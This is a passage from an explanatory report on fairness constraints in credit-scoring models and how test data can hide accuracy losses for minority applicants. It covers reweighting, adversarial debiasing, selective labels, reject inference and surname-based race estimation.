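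The adjustments must average zero across the training data. If B makes up 12 percent of the records, a δ of −0.4 for B requires a δ of about +0.05 for A. This lowers B's cutoff by 0.20 but raises A's by less than 0.03, from 0.5 to about 0.53.

In the worked example, the first model approves 96 percent of A and 80 percent of B. Once the algorithm penalizes approvals in A at all, the next model refuses A's 0.5 band, and A's approval rate falls to 90 percent. When the reward for approvals in B passes 0.4, the model approves everyone in B. That is too many, so the algorithm reduces the reward and B's approval rate returns to 80 percent. Neither of the last two models satisfies the constraint, but using each half the time approves 90 percent of both groups.

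Accuracy in A stays at 85.8 percent, while accuracy in B falls from 74 to 70 percent. Because B is 12 percent of applicants, overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on data about income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations, and reported that most approaches reduced disparities "without much impact on classifier accuracy". However, they measured overall error, which could hide a loss like the one in B.

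The random choice of model can be awkward for a lender that has to explain its decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a grid search, which tries many values of δ and keeps the single model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness, though that model may satisfy the constraint less exactly. With either method, a constraint met on the training data may not hold for new applicants. The possible error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records in each group, so a group with a hundredth as many records can have about ten times the error.

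The original method handles only yes-or-no decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to predictions with more than two classes. A lender that sorts applicants into several risk grades would need this extension.

#### Reweighting

Reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, is simpler. Before training, the developer weights the records of past borrowers so that group membership and repayment are no longer statistically related. Each record's weight is the share of borrowers who would have that combination of group and repayment outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it.

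In the worked example, 84.2 percent of group A and 66 percent of group B would repay. If the groups are equally large, reweighting makes both appear to have a 75.1 percent repayment rate. A model that can see group membership would then score a B applicant with a true repayment probability of 0.7 at about 0.78, and an A applicant with a true repayment probability of 0.85 at about 0.76.

With the first lender's cutoff of 0.8, both are refused. A's approval rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, while B's stays at 40 percent. Reweighting removes three quarters of the gap without giving anyone new a loan. Because it fixes the weights in advance, it cannot correct the remaining gap. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, reweighted models were often as accurate as possible for their level of fairness but still had substantial disparities.

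#### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. In lending, the first would predict repayment, and the second, called the adversary, would predict the applicant's group from the first model's output. If the adversary does no better than it would without that output, the predictions carry no information about the applicant's group.

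When the fairness criterion is demographic parity, the adversary receives only the repayment prediction. For equalized odds, it also receives the actual outcome. For equal opportunity, its training data contains only people who repaid.

At each step, the algorithm adjusts the first model's weights, W, by moving against this direction:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

L_P is the error in predicting repayment, L_A is the adversary's error, and ∇ gives the direction in which an error increases fastest as W changes. The first term improves the repayment prediction. The second removes any part of that change that would reduce the adversary's error. The third increases the adversary's error, and the developer sets α to control how strongly it does so.

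In a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the first model gave group membership a weight of 0.7 when trained without the adversary and −0.6 when trained with it. The negative weight cancelled the correlation between group and another input, so the model in effect applied a different standard to each group. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method satisfies the chosen criterion if training converges and several other conditions hold, but they acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet those conditions.

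### Models that cannot see group membership

All the calculations so far assume that the lender can use group membership when deciding. US law generally bars lenders from using race this way, so developers often use it only in training and leave it out of the finished model. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes. The finished model cannot apply a separate cutoff to each group, so it can change approval rates only through other features correlated with group membership.

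If those features identify the group almost perfectly, the model can reproduce separate cutoffs for each group. Wilms and Heitz found signs of this in a model that predicted income without access to the protected trait. When they compared people with the same estimated probability, the constrained model's decisions followed a different, somewhat blurred cutoff in each group. They describe only one such case but expect the pattern to be general.

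More often the features identify group membership only roughly, and the constrained model then reorders applicants within a group. Suppose a lender has a cutoff of 0.8, and two applicants from group B each have a 0.82 chance of repaying. The baseline model approves both. Suppose also that 70 percent of B but only 20 percent of A live in a certain district, and that living there does not affect repayment. To narrow the gap in approvals, the constrained model adds 0.10 to the scores of people in the district and subtracts 0.04 from everyone else's. If only one of the two applicants lives in the district, that applicant now scores 0.92 and is approved, while the other scores 0.78 and is refused.

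A third applicant from B lives in the district and has a 0.72 chance of repaying, but scores 0.82 and gets a loan. A lender with separate cutoffs for each group would first have approved the B applicant with a 0.82 chance. Approving that applicant instead would leave B's approval rate unchanged and add 0.2 expected correct decisions. A group-blind constraint can therefore increase errors within the minority group even if it does not change how many of its members get loans.

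Lipton and colleagues showed this with simulated hiring data. Past employers had hired only on work experience, and men had more of it on average. Women tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. A constrained model that was not given applicants' sex nearly equalized hiring rates by favouring people with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, who would have been hired under the old rule, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience.

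They found a milder version of this effect in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science, after altering the data to simulate past discrimination against women. The constraint turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model favours applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning, and so disadvantages women who enter male-dominated fields. In lending, the equivalent would be a minority applicant whose address, job or credit history is more typical of the majority.

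Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for the same approval rates in each group, a group-blind model can never be more accurate than separate cutoffs, because separate cutoffs always approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, with sex as the protected trait, the group-blind method they tested reduced accuracy from 82 to 74 percent and left the groups slightly further from parity. Separate cutoffs achieved parity at the same 74 percent. The group-blind method relies on an approximation that can fail, so part of that difference may come from the algorithm.

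A lender using separate cutoffs can also guarantee that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses an approval, by never raising that group's cutoff. A lender using a group-blind model cannot guarantee this, because the model lowers some applicants' scores without information about who belongs to the group.

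## What experiments on credit data have measured

Experiments on real loans usually report how a fairness constraint affects the lender's profit or the model's accuracy across all applicants. Few report accuracy for the group with fewer approvals. The published figures from one comparison of methods on a Romanian bank's loans are detailed enough to estimate it.

### Profit across seven datasets

Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight fairness methods on seven sets of loan records. The smallest, German Credit, covers 1,000 borrowers, and the largest covers 307,511. The protected group was applicants under 25, who made up between 2 and 20 percent of each dataset. The researchers compared each method with a baseline model on AUC, profit per euro lent and the gap in error rates.

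Reject option classification changes decisions only for applicants whose scores are close to the cutoff, approving those in the disadvantaged group and refusing the others. The prejudice remover adds a penalty during training when predictions depend on group membership. The table shows average changes from the baseline.

| Method | AUC | Profit | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | −8.6% | −30.7% | 74.6% smaller |
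| Reweighting | −3.2% | −23.0% | 61.2% smaller |
| Prejudice remover | +0.4% | −4.3% | 9.4% smaller |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.2% | −13.9% | 3.0% smaller |
| Equalized odds (Hardt and colleagues' method) | −16.2% | −59.7% | 11.1% larger |
| Average of all eight methods | −3.8% | −22.1% | 1.5% smaller |

Profit fell much more than AUC because AUC averages over every cutoff, while profit depends on the decisions made at a single cutoff. A study that reported only AUC would have made the loss from reweighting look small.

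The equalized odds method cost the most and still widened the gap it is designed to close. Its rules were based on few young borrowers, so it may not work as well on new ones.

Kozodoi and colleagues also plotted the best trade-offs they found on each dataset. Getting the gap below 0.2 reduced profit by 4.91 percent on average, while eliminating it reduced profit by more than 35 percent. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at fairly low cost. But 0.2 is a loose limit, because a lender could meet it while approving young applicants 19 percentage points less often than older ones, both among those who repay and among those who default. They also identified the best trade-offs from results on the test data. A lender has to choose a method before seeing how it performs on new applicants, so it should expect to lose more profit.

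The reported results do not include error rates for people under 25, so the lost profit could come from lending to more young people who default or from refusing more older people who would repay.

### A Romanian bank's loans

*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) compared twelve methods on 21,568 personal loans from a Romanian bank. Of the borrowers, 5.7 percent defaulted, and 4.09 percent were under 25, the protected group. A lender that approved everyone would be 94.3 percent accurate, so Moldovan used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters refused. Approving everyone scores 0.5 on this measure.

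The baseline logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.776. Reweighting lowered it to 0.764, and reject option classification lowered it to 0.714. Agarwal and colleagues' method, which builds the fairness constraint into training, lowered it to 0.559.

These figures cover borrowers of all ages. But Moldovan also reports the gap in approval rates between the two age groups among repayers, and the average of the gaps among repayers and defaulters. The gap among defaulters is twice that average minus the gap among repayers. Combined with each group's size and default rate, these figures give a rough estimate of the decisions about younger borrowers. About 25 percent of younger borrowers defaulted, compared with 5 percent of older ones.

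| Per 100 borrowers under 25 (estimates) | Baseline | Reweighting | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 13 | 44 | 52 |
| False refusals | 62 | 31 | 23 |
| False approvals | under 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Correct refusals | 25 | 18 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 38% | 62% | 66% |

The baseline model refused most young borrowers who went on to repay. Both methods corrected many of those errors, and accuracy for young borrowers rose sharply even though balanced accuracy for all borrowers fell. Moldovan values a loan at a gain of 0.34 if the borrower repays and a loss of 0.9 if the borrower defaults. At those values, both methods would also have roughly doubled the lender's profit on younger borrowers. But defaults rose from fewer than 1 in every 100 young borrowers to 7 or 11, depending on the method.

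Under reject option classification, the loss fell on older borrowers. The model approved about two thirds of those who repaid, compared with about three quarters under the baseline model. Reweighting barely changed decisions about older borrowers.

These estimates are imprecise because they combine rounded averages and because only about 220 borrowers under 25 defaulted. The selective labels problem also applies, since everyone in the data had received a loan.

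The reweighting result also shows a weakness in a common fairness measure, which averages the gap in approval rates among repayers with the gap among defaulters. The model approved young repayers 15 percentage points less often than older ones, and young defaulters 10 points more often. It was less accurate for the young in both groups, but the gaps had opposite signs and nearly cancelled out, giving an average of −0.026, which Moldovan counts as fair. Kozodoi and colleagues measure the gap in error rates with the same average, so a gap of zero in their results does not guarantee equalized odds. This may also help explain why their measure was so closely correlated with the gap in approval rates (rank correlation 0.95).

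### Equality from giving everyone the same answer

Three of Moldovan's methods passed all five of the paper's fairness tests on the Romanian loans. One was the disparate impact remover, which adjusts each input so that its distribution matches across groups while keeping the order of borrowers within each group. Its balanced accuracy was 0.507. The published approval gaps imply that it approved about 97 percent of older borrowers and 94 percent of younger ones. It made a profit of 0.270 per unit lent, compared with 0.269 for approving everyone.

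A model that approves everyone or refuses everyone satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, because it gives every applicant the same decision. A fairness score therefore means little unless the model can tell borrowers who repay from those who default.

The same problem affects a later comparison. Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, tested six methods on five public datasets of 678 to 38,896 usable records, with sex as the protected trait. They concluded that fairness methods balanced accuracy and fairness better than ordinary models, and singled out AdaFair, which trains a series of models, each giving more weight to records that earlier models handled badly or unfairly.

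On the largest dataset, from a 2009 data-mining competition, AdaFair had the highest accuracy, 73.5 percent, and several of its gaps between men and women were exactly zero. Its balanced accuracy, however, was 0.5. A model that gives every applicant the same answer produces this pattern. On German Credit, another method also had gaps of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

On data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, AdaFair was 81.6 percent accurate, while the best of the four ordinary models reached 75.3 percent. This advantage may reflect weak baselines more than any benefit from the constraint. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues ran the ordinary models with the software's default settings, and all four were less accurate than predicting the most common outcome for everyone, which would have been right about 78 percent of the time. They report gaps between men and women but not the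 accuracy for either, so levelling down could have occurred without showing in their results.

### Repairing a model by changing a few variables

Lenders often try to reduce a disparity by finding the input that causes it. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) developed a statistical version of this approach in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. They first test whether a model's results differ between men and women by more than chance would explain. If they do, they look for an input that drives the difference and give every applicant the same value for it, without retraining the model.

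In one study using records of retail borrowers, most models passed a fairness test once researchers removed gender as an input, but some of the more complex ones still failed. Changing a single input could be enough to make a model pass while preserving its overall performance, and this worked better than retraining. The researchers then applied the method to a second, much larger dataset.

A model that passes such a test may still be unfair, because passing shows only that the data do not contain strong evidence of a difference. A small dataset can fail to reveal even a large difference.

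Retraining a model without an input often fails to remove differences in errors between groups, because other inputs carry the same information. Atif and Giudici found this in 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017, of which 9.37 percent came from minority applicants. They removed each input in turn and retrained four models. In all four, removing the purpose of the loan most reduced the difference in prediction errors between racial groups, but the difference remained statistically significant and the models predicted noticeably worse.

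FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports similar difficulties with credit card models. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. Their four models ranged from a logistic regression with more than forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred.

The first check was whether software could identify the inputs that mattered most to a model's predictions. If a tool has picked the right inputs, changing their values should move the predictions more than changing inputs chosen at random. Some tools passed this check and others did not, and the gap between them was largest for complex models.

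When the researchers dropped or adjusted a few of the inputs they had identified as contributing to the disparity, the models became less accurate and little or no fairer. Automated methods, which adjusted many inputs at once, raised the adverse impact ratio (a minority group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's) with a smaller loss of AUC. These methods included adversarial debiasing and joint optimization, which trains a model to predict well and reduce disparities at the same time.

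The number of inputs probably explains part of the disagreement with Hurlin and colleagues. When a model has hundreds of correlated inputs and one is changed, many others still contain similar information. The two teams also set different goals, and a model can pass a significance test while its adverse impact ratio remains well below 1.

FinRegLab measured accuracy for all consumers together. It lists whether losses are concentrated in particular subgroups as a question for further research.

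### Recent mortgage studies

US lenders must report their mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, including each applicant's race and sex. Those two details make the data attractive for fairness research, but the data record whether the lender approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid. Atif and Giudici's models predicted refusals. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) likewise used approvals as the outcome to predict, with 83,808 applications from Wisconsin. Black applicants submitted 5.2 percent of them. Lenders approved 48.6 percent of the Black applicants and 67.9 percent of the white ones.

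When a study tests a model against lenders' past decisions, accuracy measures how well the model reproduces those decisions. If lenders wrongly refused a creditworthy Black applicant and the fairness-constrained model approves that person, the approval counts as an error. A model could therefore lose measured accuracy while getting better at predicting who will repay.

In *Enhancing Fairness in Financial AI Models through Constraint-Based Bias Mitigation*, Choi, Hong and colleagues used South Korean credit records, but defined who deserved a loan by a formula based on past missed payments. Under a fairness constraint, the model's accuracy in reproducing the formula's results fell from 81 percent to 75 percent. They do not break this loss down by group.

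*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) avoids the problem by linking the mortgage applications to repayment records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders. It treats women as the disadvantaged group and aims to reduce differences in the effort men and women need to qualify. It reports that its method preserved predictive performance at a modest financial cost, as measured by AUC, accuracy and the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error. Freddie Mac's records cover only loans that lenders made, so the selective labels problem remains.

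### Losses outside lending

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks, including predictions of income, reoffending and use of medical care. It used 11 measures of performance and four of fairness. Performance fell significantly in 53 percent of cases, and fairness improved significantly in 46 percent. Both got worse in 25 percent.

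The most successful method beat the others in only 30 percent of cases. Performance fell in 42 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the measure. A researcher could easily find an example with no apparent loss by trying several methods and reporting one favourable measure.

Losses are therefore common outside lending, although these results give little information about their size or who bears them. German Credit, the only lending data in the comparison, supplied two of the eight tasks.

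### Why the results disagree

#### The cutoff

A constraint's effect on a group's accuracy depends on the lender's starting cutoff, as with the two lenders in the earlier worked example, and starting cutoffs differ greatly between experiments. Kozodoi and colleagues assume that each euro lent earns 0.266 if the loan is repaid and loses 0.275 on average if the borrower defaults. Their profit formula also subtracts 0.266 per euro when the lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid. A lender maximizing this profit would approve anyone with more than a 34 percent chance of repaying.

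To maximize balanced accuracy on the Romanian loans, a lender would have to approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is more than 94 percent. Balanced accuracy gives repayers and defaulters equal weight as groups, but repayers outnumber defaulters by more than 16 to 1 in that dataset. Approving one defaulter therefore lowers the score more than refusing 16 repayers.

Extra approvals are therefore much more likely to be correct just below the second cutoff than just below the first, which probably explains much of the gain for young Romanian borrowers. In Jorgensen and colleagues' simulation, Black applicants repaid at a far lower rate, and most constraints left them worse off.

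#### The measure of accuracy

Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy can also move in opposite directions for the same borrowers. By the estimates above, the disparate impact remover roughly doubled plain accuracy for young Romanian borrowers, from 38 to 76 percent, while their balanced accuracy fell from about 0.59 to 0.55. The method approved nearly all of them, which was correct for the three quarters who repaid, but it barely distinguished repayers from defaulters.

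In Moldovan's experiment on German Credit, reject option classification barely changed overall balanced accuracy, which fell from 0.712 to 0.711, but it cut profit by about a quarter, from 0.157 to 0.119. The loss could therefore be accurately described as small or large, depending on which measure a paper reports.

#### Small groups and small datasets

Group size can distort the fairness measure as well. Atif and Giudici simulated loan applications in which the minority made up 10 percent, then added random noise to the predictions for minority applicants only. The average error for the minority roughly doubled in three of their four models, yet the fairness score improved in all four. A significance test that accounted for group size detected the harm.

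German Credit has too few young borrowers to measure their error rates precisely. About 190 of its 1,000 borrowers are under 25. Moldovan kept 30 percent of the data for testing, so the test set would include about 57 of these borrowers, about 23 of whom defaulted. Changing the decision for one of those 23 moves the group's false positive rate by more than 4 percentage points. Moldovan describes the results of reweighting on this dataset as very volatile.

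Findings of no accuracy loss on German Credit deserve caution. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025), for example, changed how a model grouped borrowers by age, loan amount and loan length. Gaps between groups narrowed while overall accuracy stayed largely stable. But the smaller group has so few people that overall accuracy could hide a substantial loss among them.

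#### How strictly the researcher enforces the constraint

FinRegLab compared models with adverse impact ratios between about 0.72 and 0.80, so even the fairest model approved minority consumers at a rate well below parity. Several of Moldovan's models reached ratios above 0.9 on the Romanian loans. Kozodoi and colleagues' results suggest that closing the last part of a gap lowers performance the most, so these studies may have found different drops in performance partly because some closed more of the gap than others.

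### Who bears the loss

| Study | Data | Protected group | Overall result | Result within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozodoi and colleagues | Seven credit datasets, 1,000 to 307,511 records | Under 25 (2–20%) | AUC down 3.8%, profit down 22.1% on average | Not reported |
| Moldovan | Romanian bank, 21,568 loans | Under 25 (4%) | Balanced accuracy down from 0.776 to between 0.500 and 0.764 | Not reported, but partly possible to estimate |
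| Moldovan | German Credit, 1,000 loans | Under 25 (19%) | Balanced accuracy down from 0.712 to between 0.454 and 0.711 | Not reported |
| Giang Thi Thu and colleagues | Five public datasets, 678 to 38,896 records | Defined by sex | From large losses to apparent gains | Gaps only |
| Hurlin and colleagues | Retail borrowers, plus a larger dataset | Defined by gender | Performance preserved | Tests for differences between groups |
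| FinRegLab | US credit card models | Minority consumers | Smaller AUC loss with automated methods | Not reported |
| Choi and colleagues | South Korean credit records | Defined by gender, age or nationality | Accuracy down from 81% to 75% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Five datasets, mostly outside lending, 1,000 to 45,222 records | Defined by sex, race or age | Performance down in 53% of cases | Gaps only |

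Only Moldovan's Romanian results allow even a rough count of who bears the loss. Five of the twelve methods can be compared with the published baseline. Six others build fairness into training and started from different baselines, and the twelfth has the same figures as another method, probably by mistake.

Of those five methods, three lowered balanced accuracy for borrowers under 25 and two raised it. Four lowered it for older borrowers, and in each of those four the older group lost more accuracy than the younger one. The fifth, reweighting, left accuracy for older borrowers about the same. These counts come from one bank and concern age, so they cannot show how often a constraint would reduce accuracy for Black or Hispanic applicants in the United States.

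## How unrepresentative test data distorts the measured loss

Researchers measure how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy by running the baseline and constrained models on a test set, a batch of records kept out of training. The result applies to a lender only if those records resemble its applicants. Test sets often contain few minority applicants, lack repayment outcomes for people the lender refused, or rely on guesses about applicants' group membership. These faults usually make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is, although some can distort it in either direction.

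### Dilution

Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set. If the minority's share is w, then:

change in overall accuracy = w × (change for the minority) + (1 − w) × (change for everyone else)

In the earlier worked example, the constraint lowered accuracy in group B by 6.4 points at the second lender and left decisions about group A unchanged. Overall accuracy falls by 3.2 points if B makes up half the test set, by 0.64 points if B makes up 10 percent, and by only 0.13 points if B makes up 2 percent. With B at 10 percent, a gain of about 0.7 points for everyone else would offset the drop in overall accuracy and hide B's loss.

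The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each group. A researcher can also add minority records to the test set, but the overall accuracy figure then describes a population that the lender does not serve. Even a separate figure for all Black applicants could hide a large loss of accuracy among those with thin credit files.

### Small samples

Reporting accuracy by group exposes a second problem, which is that the minority group may be too small to measure. For a group of n applicants with accuracy a, the 95 percent margin of error is about:

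1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 100 minority applicants in the test data and an accuracy of 74 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 8.6 percentage points either way. The margin is wider for error rates because each is calculated from only part of the group. If 34 of the 100 applicants would default and the model approves 59 percent of those 34, the margin on that false positive rate is about 17 points.

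Running both models on the same applicants gives a more precise comparison, because only the cases where they disagree affect the difference. Let D be the share of applicants on whom the models disagree and d the drop in accuracy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about this many applicants:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d²

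If the models disagree on 10 percent of minority applicants and the constrained model is 2 percentage points less accurate, detecting that loss takes about 1,950 minority applicants. The test set needs about 19,500 records if minority applicants make up 10 percent of it, and almost 98,000 if they make up 2 percent. Testing each model on a different sample would take about 7,700 minority applicants per model.

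Larger losses are much easier to detect. The second lender's constraint changes 16 percent of decisions in B and lowers accuracy by 6.4 points. About 300 applicants would be enough to detect a loss of that size.

A small sample can overstate or understate a loss, but researchers who treat "no significant difference" as "no loss" tend to understate it. Suppose the models with and without a fairness constraint disagree on 20 of 200 minority applicants and are equally accurate on the sample. The 95 percent interval still runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 4.4 points. Reporting this interval makes the uncertainty clear.

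### Small groups and reused training data

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) shows how much small groups can affect a study's conclusions. Narla ran eight evaluations of a Fairlearn tool that sets separate cutoffs for each group, covering lending, reoffending, income, education and health care. The main measure was the largest difference between any two groups in the share receiving a positive prediction.

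The method reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 model-dataset combinations where the disparity began above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 0.05.

All five exceptions in the high-disparity cases reversed under one of two checks. Four came from the reoffending and income data, where a few very small groups determined the result. The reoffending test set had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the disparity appeared to rise from 0.545 to 0.714, but among groups with at least 30 test records it fell from 0.385 to 0.187.

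The fifth exception was a random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics. Narla had chosen its cutoffs using the model's training records. The model had fitted those records perfectly, so its scores for them were a poor guide to its scores for new students. With those cutoffs the disparity rose from 0.235 to 0.363, but with cutoffs chosen on held-out records it fell to 0.007.

The counts are less reliable than they appear. Five of the 14 high-disparity cases use the same law school data, and if that evaluation is counted once, 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 cases improved. The four near-fair cases come from only two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was from 0.018 to 0.019.

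One of those datasets came from Lending Club, a US online lending platform. Narla grouped its borrowers by income, not race, and did not calculate how much the fairness constraint reduced accuracy. Before the constraint, one model predicted default for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the highest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4 percent.

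Only 20 percent of the borrowers defaulted. If a lender refused everyone predicted to default, it would therefore turn away at least 20 people who could repay out of every 100 borrowers, compared with fewer than 4 before. Some of this increase may come from the software choosing cutoffs to maximize balanced accuracy, while the baseline used the standard cutoff.

### Applicants the lender refused

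Even a very large test set can leave out the people a constraint affects most. Researchers usually test models on past loans because repayment is only observed for applicants who were approved, which is known as the selective labels problem. But a constraint that raises minority approvals mostly changes decisions about people the lender used to refuse.

Under the constraint, the second lender newly approves 160 people from B's lowest band, 112 of whom default. None of these people appear in its records of past loans. On those records the two models make the same decisions, so both are 75 percent accurate for B and the measured loss in accuracy is zero, although the actual loss is 6.4 points.

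The same kind of test would also miss the first lender's 8-point gain in accuracy for B and the 160 extra defaults. But it would detect the harm from levelling down, because the people the lender newly refuses are among its past borrowers.

Refused applicants can greatly outnumber borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 Lending Club applications from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. Repayment is therefore unknown for about 86 percent of applicants.

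*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data that few researchers can get. Monedo, a company offering small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66 percent defaulted, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo approved in the usual way.

In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, testing a model on past loans suggested that 1.4 percent of the people it approved would default. On a representative sample, 21 percent did. The researchers did not compare protected groups, so their results do not show whether the error is larger for minority applicants.

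A lender can measure demographic parity for all applicants because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out, it depends only on the lender's decisions and not on repayment. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require knowing who would have repaid. A lender could therefore confirm that its model meets demographic parity without any evidence of how the constraint affects accuracy.

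### Reject inference

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. In a common version, the lender fits a model to its past loans, uses it to predict repayment for refused applicants, and treats those predictions as outcomes when it trains or tests a new model.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, set out two assumptions behind this method. With X standing for an applicant's recorded features, they are:

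- P(repay | X, approved) = P(repay | X). Among applicants with the same recorded features, those approved and those refused would repay at the same rate.
- P(approved | X) > 0 for every X. Every type of applicant had some chance of approval.

The first assumption fails when a loan officer acts on information missing from the data. If an officer refuses people after seeing a court judgment that the model does not include, refused applicants will be riskier than approved ones who look the same in the records. Reject inference will then predict too few defaults among the refused applicants.

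A strict cutoff violates the second assumption. The second lender has never approved anyone in B's lowest band, so it can only guess their repayment rate by extrapolating from the higher bands. If it guesses 50 percent when the true rate is 30 percent, it will estimate that approving them would not reduce accuracy.

If we assume nothing about the 160 new borrowers, the effect on B's accuracy could be anywhere from a 16-point loss to a 16-point gain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the broader problem of what we can learn from such data about the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness.

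Statisticians sometimes try to relax the first assumption with a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but did not influence approval once repayment and the other features are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable shadow variable in either of two credit datasets. Bücker argues this is to be expected, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps.

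#### Testing reject inference

Coston and colleagues examined 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9 percent of them, and 2.0 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers compared applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions with everyone else, but did not study race.

Nobody knew how the refused applicants would have repaid, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults, using models fitted to the bank's data, to test each method on every applicant. Models that used reject inference ranked applicants more accurately than models trained only on funded loans. Every method appeared to produce smaller disparities between regions when the researchers tested it on funded applicants alone than when they tested it on all applicants.

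The simulation favours reject inference because both of the method's assumptions largely hold by design. Funding and default depended only on recorded features, so no hidden information made refused applicants riskier.

The benefit was smaller on Monedo's real data. Kozodoi and colleagues' best method raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668. They found more value in correcting how they tested the model. Their procedure uses an earlier credit score to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default, then randomly assigns repayment or default based on that probability. It calculates the model's performance on approved and refused applicants together, and repeats this with new random outcomes until the average settles. Its AUC estimates were typically off by about 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they tested only on approved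 loans.

A lender can avoid most of these assumptions by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. To test a constraint, it needs to sample only the applicants whom the new model would approve and the old one would refuse. Some of them will default, which will harm the borrowers as well as the lender.

### Fairness adjustments fitted to past loans

Missing outcomes can also distort the fairness constraint. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied models that satisfy equal opportunity among past borrowers but violate it among all applicants. They call the remaining gap residual unfairness.

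For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants who would repay, with scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. In the past, the lender approved all 100 in A but only the 50 in B with scores above 0.8. A developer then sets cutoffs so that 80 percent of each group's past borrowers who repaid would qualify. The cutoff is 0.68 for A and 0.84 for B. Among all applicants who would repay, the lender now approves 80 percent in A but only 40 percent in B.

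The past lender demanded higher scores from group B, so the loan records show higher scores for group B borrowers who repaid than would be found among all group B applicants able to repay. The developer sees no gap and sets a cutoff for group B that is too high. Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt" and prove that it can leave the same group disadvantaged even after a fairness adjustment.

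They also simulated 100,000 loan applicants, split evenly between two groups. Past approvals depended on applicants' number of bank accounts and record of late payments. An adjustment fitted only to the approved loans consistently set a higher cutoff for the disadvantaged group than one fitted to all applicants.

Kallus and Zhou correct for this by giving more weight to past loans that the lender was less likely to approve. If the lender approved one in four applicants of a certain type, each of those loans counts four times. The weights rely on the same assumptions as reject inference, so they would not help in the example above, where the lender never approved anyone in B with a score below 0.8.

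One test of this effect outside lending used records of police stops in New York. In the police data, a model adjusted for equal opportunity wrongly targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. In data reweighted to match the city's population, the rate was still 11 percent for white people but 14 to 20 percent for the other groups.

### Estimated race

US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. Lenders and regulators therefore often estimate it from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The probability that a person with surname s living in area g belongs to racial group r is:

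P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The sum is over all racial groups r′. Suppose 60 percent of people with a particular surname are Black and 40 percent are white. Suppose also that an area is home to three of every 100,000 Black Americans and one of every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is 0.6 × 3 / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1), or 82 percent.

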